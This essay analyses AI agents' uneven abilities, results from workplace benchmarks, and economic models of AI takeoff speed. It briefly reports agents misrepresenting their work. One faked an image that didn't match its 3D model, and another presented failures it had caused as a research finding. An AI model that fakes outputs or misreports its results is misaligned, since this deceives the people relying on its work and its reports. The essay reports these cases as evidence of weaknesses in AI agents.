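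Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining gaps in Fable 5.2 are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are also harder to classify, because a common label such as "low quality" describes the finished work and gives little idea of which ability was missing. For example, a reader's comment on an Epoch AI article divides failures on freelance projects into work below a professional standard (45.6%) and incomplete or malformed files (35.7%). Either could result from bad planning, poor visual judgment, clumsy use of software or a failure to check the work.

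### Freelance projects do not get harder with length

Those figures come from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports a best rate of 15.8%, for Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index first came out, less than a year earlier.

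Part of the increase may come from a better setup for the agents. Each one had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticised its work until it was satisfactory or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety set the usual limit at $50 per project but allowed Fable 5 $150 because it costs more to run.

On these projects, the agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the work takes people longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art or programming jobs that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. This is a serious problem for any theory that explains failure by the number of steps alone. Ord's formula may describe software tasks well because longer software tasks contain more steps of a similar kind, whereas a short animation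 job and a long spreadsheet job require different abilities.

The Center for AI Safety considers using professional software through its on-screen controls one of agents' weakest skills, and its attempt to automate the judging supports this. The automated judge, which had to open each file and inspect it as a client would, accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model, a difference anyone who opened the 3D model could see. A weakness in using software can therefore undermine both the work and the checking of it, which removes much of the benefit of extra attempts.

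### High marks, unacceptable work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the October 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

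In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. The agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out. They generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis.

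*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models in November. None met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level that Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

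Poor judgement of quality may help explain the other weaknesses. An agent has no reason to revise a draft if it can't tell that the draft is poor. The Center for AI Safety likewise found that its agents overrated their own work, and it got better results by adding the critic. If one ability limits agents across very different kinds of work, judging quality is the best candidate. But better judgement alone would not give an agent a new research idea or the ability to transcribe music.

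If one weak ability causes an agent's failures, the agent should get a high average mark but produce no fully acceptable work. Suppose each job has ten requirements, and an agent always meets the first nine but never the tenth. Its average mark is 90%, but none of its work is acceptable. If it instead has an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement, its average is the same, but about 35% of its jobs are acceptable. If it meets every requirement in 90% of jobs and none in the rest, its average is still 90%, and 90% of its jobs are acceptable.

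The gap in Epoch AI's results therefore rules out the last pattern, but it can't on its own distinguish a consistent weak link from scattered mistakes. If an agent made scattered mistakes and had an 82% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, only 14% of its jobs would be acceptable, and it would have almost an even chance of failing all five jobs in a set. The kinds of mistakes are better evidence, and those in the research tasks were related failures of judgement, which looks more like a weak link than scattered mistakes.

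Epoch AI also dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. The organisation now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once AI can do them tends to leave a count of zero tasks that AI can do, however many it has already taken over, because the test then covers only the remaining work.

### Missing context, vague instructions and strict grading

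Agents may also fail because they lack context rather than ability. An employee knows what colleagues discussed last week and why the previous project went wrong, and an agent often does not. METR tries to avoid this problem by giving people and agents the same instructions on self-contained tasks. The times it records for people are therefore closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. Missing context can't explain much of the drop in agents' success on METR's longer tasks, but it may explain why agents with long time horizons still struggle in an office.

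A lack of background is a poor explanation for some of Epoch AI's examples. Fable 5.1 had seen the house style, and GPT-6 Astra had itself chosen the limit that ruined its experiment, so more background would not obviously have prevented either mistake.

Vague instructions are harder to rule out as a cause of failure. Agents do worse on open-ended work, where the person giving the task may not have said, or even known, what a good result would be. For each project in the Remote Labor Index, at least one professional produced satisfactory work for the same client, so the projects were possible. But freelancers can usually ask the client questions, while an agent working alone has to guess. Working out what someone wants is also part of many jobs, so an agent that needs perfect instructions has a weakness, even if a better brief would hide it.

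Grading can be too lenient or too strict. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, so the tests were too lenient as a measure of finished work. METR adds that agents might do better with human feedback. Human programmers also revise their first drafts after feedback, so judging agents on a first draft alone can be too strict a test of whether they can program.

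Some tests of whole jobs also give much higher success rates. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities changed and the agent had to follow an organisation's rules. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. Length and complexity alone evidently do not make the best agents fail.

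A pass-or-fail standard also groups very different outcomes together. A report fails Epoch AI's test whether an employee would need ten minutes to correct it or would have to start over. In the first case, the report still saves most of a day's work if the employee can find the mistakes quickly.

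## Can an AI system's strengths make up for its weaknesses?

An AI agent with several weaknesses can still do good work if its strengths compensate for them. For example, an agent that can't remember last week may be able to reread its files. But an AI system's abilities may not be separate. If they all came from one underlying ability, the system would have no distinct weaknesses to compensate for, and developers could improve all its abilities by improving that one.

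### One number for many tests

Benchmark scores give that idea some support. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave each model a single capability number, C. Most models have taken only a few of the tests, so the method also estimates how difficult each benchmark is, D, and how steeply scores on it rise, a. It then predicts each score with this curve:

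score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the predictions closest to the real scores. Some models have scores on both old and new tests, so even models with no test in common can be compared. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

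A single number per model accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the scores differently, by searching for the weighted sum of benchmarks that captures the most variation. The best sum captures about half the variation and gives the main benchmarks similar positive weights. The second-best, which is barely distinguishable from chance, is high for models that are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author's recognised this as a description of Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues found the same specialisation, with Claude models beating their predicted scores on a coding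 benchmark and falling short on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found a single general factor in language models and another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It argues that this kind of analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities, which AI benchmarks may not do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

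A more basic problem is that these methods can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test of memory, the scores don't vary, so there is nothing for a factor to explain. A single index could therefore fit the data almost perfectly even if every model had the same severe weakness.

### Why correlated abilities can still be weak links

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the two come from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. These correlations don't imply that strength in one area can stand in for strength in another.

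Suppose three generations of a model score 20, 50 and 80 on both planning and vision. The two scores are perfectly correlated, so one number is enough to describe each model. Suppose also that the quality of a model's work on some task equals the lower of its two scores. Raising the newest model's planning from 80 to 100 then adds nothing, because its vision is still at 80. The scores are correlated because developers improved both abilities together. The elasticity of substitution, σ, instead describes how performance on a task responds when only one ability improves, and in this example it is zero.

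Some of the correlation also comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI points out that a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test. Among models released within a few months of one another, rankings are more likely to differ from one benchmark to the next.

Correlation is better evidence about how fast weaknesses disappear, the other half of the dispute. If every ability improves whenever a developer trains a better model, weak abilities catch up without anyone working on them. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" explanation of the single factor. In its "contingent" explanation, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on each one separately. Benchmark scores look about the same either way.

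Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which they would hardly need if one underlying ability determined performance in every field. If the contingent explanation is right, models will keep improving in all areas only as long as developers can pay for each improvement.

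### Ten abilities and one zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It draws its list of ten abilities from human psychology instead of benchmark data, using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score.

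| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

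Researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged". The zero for memory storage means that neither model could keep anything it learned from one conversation to the next, a shared weakness that a single index would hide. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a model without this memory must relearn the context every time. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. The scores show that the abilities are uneven, but they don't measure how much work fails for lack of memory, so the claim that the weakest ability limits the rest relies on the analogy.

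The published scores stop at GPT-5, and the scale ends at the level of a well-educated adult, so it could not record much of the progress since then. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, for example, and AI systems have since proved new theorems. The weakness in learning has persisted. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models still lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result. The gap between AI's best and worst abilities has therefore probably grown, even though the typical ability has improved.

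### Choosing an average means choosing σ

The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so ten extra points in mathematics would offset a loss of ten points in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. Fourati's alternative is a family of means with an adjustable exponent, p, where s is the score for each ability:

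M = [average of s^p over all abilities]^(1/p)

This is the CES function again, with p in place of ρ, so σ = 1/(1 − p). Choosing how to average abilities therefore also means choosing how far one ability can replace another. The table applies five versions of the average to GPT-5's profile, first unchanged and then with memory storage raised from 0% to 30%, a scenario Fourati also considers.

| Mean | p | σ | GPT-5 | With 30% memory storage |
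|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | ∞ | 57% | 60% |
| In between | 0.5 | 2 | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric | 0 | 1 | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.5 | 0% | 49% |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 0% | 30% |

The improvement in memory raises the arithmetic mean by 3 points and the geometric mean by 54. While memory was at zero, progress in other abilities could not have raised the geometric mean at all. Once no ability is at zero, the first four rows are fairly close together, and only the minimum is still far below them.

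The zero for memory also causes a technical problem, because it makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati reports 16% for GPT-5 by replacing the zero with one millionth of the human level. A floor of 1% would give 39%. Nobody can measure such tiny amounts of memory, so the 16% means little by itself. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on the difficult reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to the 58% Fourati reports for the arithmetic mean. This is weak support for the preferred measure, because a benchmark's designers decide how hard it is, and a slightly easier one would have matched a different mean.

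The stricter means also depend on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, half marks for induction, and a zero for adapting to unstated rules. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of these parts, the score falls from 70% to 19%, even with the zero replaced by the same tiny positive value. With enough subdivisions, almost any system or person would score zero on something.

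The choice of mean makes no difference at the very top of the scale, because even an arithmetic mean reaches 100% only when every ability does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as requiring parity in every ability. Different means give different scores only for systems that fall short of 100%, and no single σ is right for those systems because the right value depends on the task. For example, the auditory score includes keeping a musical beat, which is essential for a drummer but irrelevant to a tax adviser. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, since a system at 90% overall with no memory storage would still be severely limited.

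### What workarounds achieve

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a system's use of a strength to get around a weakness, and warn that it creates a brittle illusion of generality. That is a fair complaint when the goal is to measure general intelligence, but whether the work gets done, and at what cost, matters more for takeoff.

**Long context windows.** A context window is the text a model can take into account at once, and some are now large enough for an agent to work with a whole codebase without having learned it. This works well for a day's work, but the amount of rereading grows quickly over longer periods. An agent that adds one page of notes a day and rereads all of them each morning reads 55 pages in ten days and 5,050 in a hundred. Developers can reduce the computation this takes by storing some of the results, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that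 long contexts also overload a model's attention and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. More context can also make performance worse, as in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where some models did worse because their own earlier mistakes were still in the conversation.

**External memory.** An agent can also write things down and look them up later. In the same experiment, DeepSeek's R1, which reasons in writing, did more than 16 times as many additions in one turn as its counterpart without written reasoning. R1's training also differed, so writing doesn't explain the whole difference. Search tools let an agent look up facts, which reduces made-up answers, but they help only when the agent knows what to look for. An employee who has spent a year with a difficult client has learned many things that nobody wrote down, and Hendrycks and colleagues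 doubt that retrieving documents can replace this kind of learning. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, which would remove the weakness instead of working around it.

Tools can make up for some of an AI system's weaknesses. A calculator, for example, makes up completely for bad arithmetic if the system knows what to calculate. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three measures, but it found no acceleration on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code. These restrictions may be the reason, which would suggest that tools matter more generally. However, developers may also simply not have trained models for such conditions, and Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Tools are not enough when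 a system is bad at using them. The agents in the Remote Labor Index had access to more than 30 professional programs, and the best agent still failed 84% of the projects.

Developers can run many copies of a model on the same problem and keep the best result. In METR's tests on longer tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, one attempt per task would solve roughly 50% of the longer tasks. Unlimited attempts, with a perfect check for correct results, would raise that only to about 67%.

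**Teams of agents.** One agent can do the work while another criticises it, which improved results in the Remote Labor Index. The gain is smaller when the critic misses the same errors. The index's automated judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human judges did. If it accepted every project that people would have accepted, only about 35% of the work it approved would be acceptable to a client, though that is more than five times the rate among all the projects. Teams could also combine models with different strengths, with Claude writing the code and Gemini looking at the images. The single factor in the benchmark data limits how much this can add, because a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at most others.

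Each workaround is most effective when the weakness is narrow and someone can tell whether the result is right. Choosing among a hundred drafts of a business strategy takes taste, whereas evaluating a calculator's answer doesn't.

### Mathematics and open-ended work

AI has made its fastest progress in mathematics, where it now discovers new proofs. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026. Mathematics has the unusual advantage that software can check a proof.

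Checking answers helps in two ways. During training, developers can remove weaknesses by letting a model attempt millions of problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers, a method called reinforcement learning. When the model is in use, it can make many attempts and discard the failures, which makes up for its unreliability. Open-ended work, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's effort, has neither advantage. Even in mathematics, as the podcast discusses, it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was valuable.

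In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their project, CRUX, they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

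This is good evidence of a gap, but one round of rejections can't show that the gap is growing. A paper that just misses the standard is rejected along with a worthless one, so agents could improve a lot before any result changed. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which should help. Agents have improved at open-ended work by other measures. For example, the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year, though a better setup may explain part of the rise.

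Epoch AI's acceleration results are better evidence that the gap is widening, since the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. But progress on WeirdML didn't accelerate, even though software can score it automatically. Being easy to check seems to make fast progress possible but not guarantee it, and developers may also have to target that kind of task. This fits the contingent view of general capability.

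In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same progress. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After watching AI advance in fields where results can be verified, Patel now expects it to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

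On this view, AI systems need only become good enough at AI research to fix weaknesses such as poor judgement or a missing memory. Skill at mathematics doesn't have to make up for them. Patel can therefore agree that today's models lack basic learning abilities and still expect a fast takeoff. The claim concerns how quickly weak links disappear, so it would hold even if σ between abilities were zero.

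The disagreement is largely about whether AI research resembles mathematics. Parts of it do, since a training run ends with numbers that software can compare, and an agent can try thousands of small changes and keep those that help. Other parts, such as choosing a question, designing a fair experiment and noticing that a surprising result is a bug, resemble the work that the CRUX reviewers rejected. We can infer little from the rejected papers about how fast AI will improve if progress can come from the checkable parts alone. But if those parts soon run out of easy gains without new ideas, the reviewers found the weak link that most limits progress.

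## How do forecasts of AI takeoff treat the last tasks that machines cannot do?

AI may keep improving for years at work whose results can be checked while its judgement lags. The length of takeoff then depends on how much harder the last tasks are to automate than typical ones. Every forecasting model needs an assumption about this difference in difficulty, and in the most detailed early model that assumption matters more than the elasticity of substitution, σ.

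### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson measures AI progress in effective compute, the number of calculations that go into training an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If an algorithm from 2025 needs a tenth as many calculations as one from 2020 to reach the same performance, each calculation in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run in the world:

effective compute = algorithm quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

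Davidson then assigned a training requirement to each share of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all of them would take 10³⁶ calculations with 2020 algorithms, and training it to do 20% of them would take 10³². The ratio of the two, 10,000, is the "effective FLOP gap" (a FLOP is one calculation). Davidson thought any gap from about 10 to about 100,000,000 was plausible.

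The full-length *Takeoff speeds report* explains how the gap determines the rest of the curve. Each tenfold increase in effective compute unlocks more tasks than the one before. Measured in factors of ten, the distance from 1% of tasks to 20% is half the distance from 20% to 100%, so with the best-guess values AI can do 1% of tasks at 10³⁰ calculations. Davidson thought the first distance was probably at least as long as the second, but in some scenarios that would have meant that existing AI could already do far more of the world's work than its revenue suggested. He therefore chose the shape of the curve partly for convenience, and did not derive it from data on the hardest tasks.

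According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model then combines tasks using three CES functions, which cover goods and services, research on computer hardware, and research on AI algorithms. With Davidson's best-guess σ of two-thirds, automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64. The lower figures apply if AI only keeps pace with people on each task, and the higher ones if AI labour is unlimited.

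Some tasks in each function require equipment or, in research on algorithms, computing power for experiments. Neither people nor AI can do these tasks, so bottlenecks remain even after AI can do every cognitive task. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour without any extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

Finally, automation feeds back into effective compute. AI that does part of the research on chips and algorithms speeds up progress in both, which makes it possible to train AI that can do more of the research. With the original parameter values, each doubling of cumulative research spending produced about five doublings of calculations per dollar and about 1.25 doublings of algorithm quality. Automation also makes the world richer, which pays for larger training runs. Davidson assumed that investors would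 "wake up" when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, and that spending would then grow faster.

The results depended on how much of this Davidson included. In the simplest calculation, effective compute grew tenfold every two years, so AI crossed the gap in about eight years. The full model gave a takeoff of 12 years without help from AI and five years with it. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth longer than 12.5. The model's website gives a median of 3.6 years.

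These figures are now mainly of historical interest, though the model's structure has held up better. When Davidson chose the inputs, the world was spending around $20 billion a year on research into AI algorithms, and the largest known training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

### Why a narrow gap gives a fast takeoff

A simplified version of the model shows how the gap and σ interact. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every two years without AI's help, and every tenfold increase within the gap automates the same number of additional tasks. Suppose also that AI speeds up this growth by as much as the limit for workers who move between tasks allows, (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where α is the automated share. If T is the time that crossing the gap would take without AI's help, and k = 1/(1 − σ), the time with its help is:

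T × 0.8^k/(k + 1)

The table gives the result in years.

| Gap | No help from AI | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 million | 16 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The times with AI's help are lower limits, because they assume unlimited AI labour and ignore the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Even so, a gap of 100 with strict weakest links (σ = 0) takes slightly less time than a gap of 10,000 with σ = 0.5. AI still helps when σ is 0 because researchers move to the remaining tasks. If they couldn't move, the times without AI's help would apply, though takeoff with a gap of 10 would still last only two years.

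A weak link slows progress only until machines can do the task. If the hardest tasks need ten times as much effective compute as the easier ones, ordinary growth in spending, chips and algorithms soon provides enough to automate them, however tightly they limit output in the meantime. Strong complementarity then produces a short delay followed by a large jump.

Davidson's simulations also include fast takeoffs that depend little on feedback. In one scenario in the *Takeoff speeds report*, with inputs chosen to make takeoff fast, takeoff lasted 0.9 years without any speed-up from automation and 0.4 years with it. With cautious inputs, it lasted 46.5 years without the speed-up and 27 with it. The scenarios differ in more than the size of the gap, but the inputs clearly affected the length of takeoff more than the feedback did. Small gaps are also quick to cross because a company can devote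 a larger share of the world's existing chips to one training run. Davidson estimated that crossing a gap of 100 would take two to three years without help from AI.

Davidson also varied one input at a time to see how much each affected takeoff. The amount of training needed for full automation had the largest effect, the gap ranked second, and the extent to which unautomated cognitive tasks hold back research ranked sixth. This ranking depends on how widely Davidson let each input vary, and the gap may rank high partly because its range was so wide, from 10 to as much as 100 million.

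A slower takeoff can still bring full automation earlier. Suppose full automation still requires 10³⁶ calculations, but the gap between that and the requirement for AI able to do 20% of tasks is wider. Takeoff then lasts longer, but the 20% stage needs less training and arrives sooner. This gives AI more time to speed up research, so full automation also comes earlier.

The gap can also shrink if AI systems use more computing power on each task. Davidson expected that by the time anyone could train an AI to do every cognitive task, there would be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies of it. A less capable system could use that computing power to make many attempts and pick the best. In one OpenAI experiment, generating 100 solutions to mathematics problems and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought such methods could reduce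 the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. That estimate is optimistic for the last tasks, because the tasks that are hardest for AI are often hard to check.

### Tasks with and without a limit on difficulty

Davidson's model always has a finish line, because some finite amount of training is enough for every task. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also consider what happens if there isn't one. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do the task. Machines can do every task below a threshold, I, which grows exponentially, and tasks combine through a CES function with σ below 1. People alone do the share above the threshold, 1 − α. The two main cases are:

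endless tail: 1 − α = I^(−λ)

bounded difficulty: 1 − α = 1 − log I/log I_max

If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, λ (lambda) is how quickly hard tasks become rare, and the human share of tasks falls by the same percentage every year without reaching zero. If there is a limit, I_max is the complexity of the hardest task, and the human share falls in a straight line until machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh set the date of full automation at 20 years in one scenario and five in another, to match a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. This date is therefore an input to their model, and only the economic consequences are outputs. Growth is around ten times as fast in the scenarios with a limit as in the one without, especially in the five-year version.

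The two cases can look misleadingly similar for years. Suppose people now do 80% of tasks. In one case, their share falls in a straight line to zero over eight years, and in the other, it halves every two years.

| Years from now | Human share, bounded difficulty | Human share, endless tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | 10% | 7% |
| 8 | 0% | 5% |

For the first seven years, the automated share is higher in the scenario where automation never finishes than in the one where it does. A rapidly rising automated share is therefore weak evidence that full automation is near.

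Growth can be fast even if machines never take over every task. If the human share of tasks halves every two years and σ is 0.5, the limit on output doubles every year. Takeoff would never end by Davidson's measure, but it could be very fast by Christiano's, which depends only on output. Tadepalli also assumes that the human share of AI research never reaches zero, and still finds that a software intelligence explosion is possible.

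Korinek and Suh point out that automating more tasks raises output only if there are enough machines to do them, so the last human tasks are no longer the weak link when machines are scarce. Suppose the economy has ten machines per worker, and a machine can do as much as a worker on any automated task. Automating 91% of tasks raises output elevenfold, and automating the remaining 9% adds nothing because it only spreads the same machines more thinly. With one machine per worker, output doubles at 50% automation and then stops rising. These thresholds depend on the number of machines and are the same for every σ between 0 and 1.

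Some tasks may stay with humans for reasons other than technical difficulty. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, whose work society may decide to keep human. In another of their scenarios, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, but legal or cultural barriers leave an endless tail of tasks that are not automated. A new law might shorten such a tail, but more computing power would not.

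They also assume that the list of tasks never changes. They argue that a new occupation such as prompt engineering only recombines small tasks that people already did, including defining a goal, writing instructions and judging the result. Under this assumption, new human work is less likely to keep appearing, because AI that can do all the small tasks can also do any new combination of them. But an AI system may do each small task well in isolation and still lose track of the whole, as agents often do on long projects.

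### Letting investment respond

Davidson's model sets investment by fixed rules, while in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) a planner chooses investment to make people as well off as possible over time. The amounts of computing power used to train and run AI together determine how many tasks AI can do and how much work it supplies on each. The model calculates paths for automation, investment and output. Users can change how much computing power full automation requires and how strongly AI and human work complement each other, so the computing power needed for the last tasks is the user's assumption, as it is in Davidson's model.

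Users also choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce for good. When machines do 95% of tasks, this choice alone changes the limit on output by a factor of 20. The real outcome is probably between these two cases, but Epoch AI didn't model that because workers would then have to consider which tasks AI will automate next.

An optional part of *GATE* makes investors unsure how much computing power automation requires. They revise their beliefs as they see what AI can do, and may invest less in the meantime. Expectations about the last tasks can therefore affect takeoff long before AI reaches them. If investors overestimate how far away the hardest tasks are, they will build fewer data centres, and AI will take longer to reach those tasks.

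Epoch AI acknowledges that the fixed set of tasks and the simple rule for automating them are limitations. New tasks could appear, and manual work may be hard to automate for different reasons than mental work. A single scale of difficulty can't represent a task that needs a better robot hand instead of a larger training run.

### Using milestones in AI research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, uses milestones in AI research instead of shares of tasks to forecast takeoff. The milestones are AI that automates coding, AI with superhuman research judgement, and superintelligence. For each step between them, the forecasters estimate how long people would take without AI's help and divide by how much AI speeds up research at that stage. For example, if people would need four years to get from automated coding to superhuman judgement, and automated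 coding makes research five times as fast, the step takes about ten months. In AI 2027, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

The 2025 forecast accounts for weak links in its estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Under the formula for workers who move between tasks, free and unlimited coding makes research five times as fast only if coding was 80% of the work (for σ = 0) or 55% (for σ = 0.5). If coding was a smaller part of AI research, the speed-up would be smaller and the next milestone would take longer to reach. Tadepalli groups the forecast with models that treat research as a single quantity and so don't distinguish between AI that can do more tasks and AI that does the same tasks more efficiently.

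The project's later model treats coding and research judgement separately, so it can represent a period in which AI writes all the code while people still choose the experiments. This theory of the last tasks is more specific than a curve and easier to prove wrong. The forecasters expect automation to be less uneven than their critics do, partly because they think research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, carries over fairly well between subjects, so AI would not have to acquire it separately in each one.

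Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues are more cautious in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They list a lack of taste among the reasons why human labour might become a bottleneck. They also separate "narrow" abilities, such as improving AI on research benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that most valuable work needs. AI could reach every milestone in narrow research and still be unable to do a long tail of tasks elsewhere in the economy.

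### Just beyond the typical tasks, or far beyond?

Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives arguments for both a narrow gap and a wide one. One argument for a narrow gap compares people with chimpanzees. A human brain has about three times as many connections as a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do 20% of human cognitive tasks even with the best possible training. Training an AI model three times larger on three times as much data takes roughly ten times as many calculations, so if the comparison holds, the gap might be only about tenfold. Differences in brain size among people also suggest a narrow gap. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five more IQ points, so one three times as large might add about 60, although that is a very speculative extrapolation.

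A better argument for a narrow gap is that jobs are hard to automate partially. Their tasks depend on one another, and firms have usually taken decades to reorganise around new machines, which they won't have time to do if AI improves quickly. AI that can readily take over 20% of the work must then fit into jobs designed for people, which requires much of the context and flexibility it would need to do the whole job. This narrows the gap by making the first 20% harder to automate, so the argument can hold even if the last tasks are hard. It is less convincing where AI can do a large, separate piece of work, such as writing software to a clear specification.

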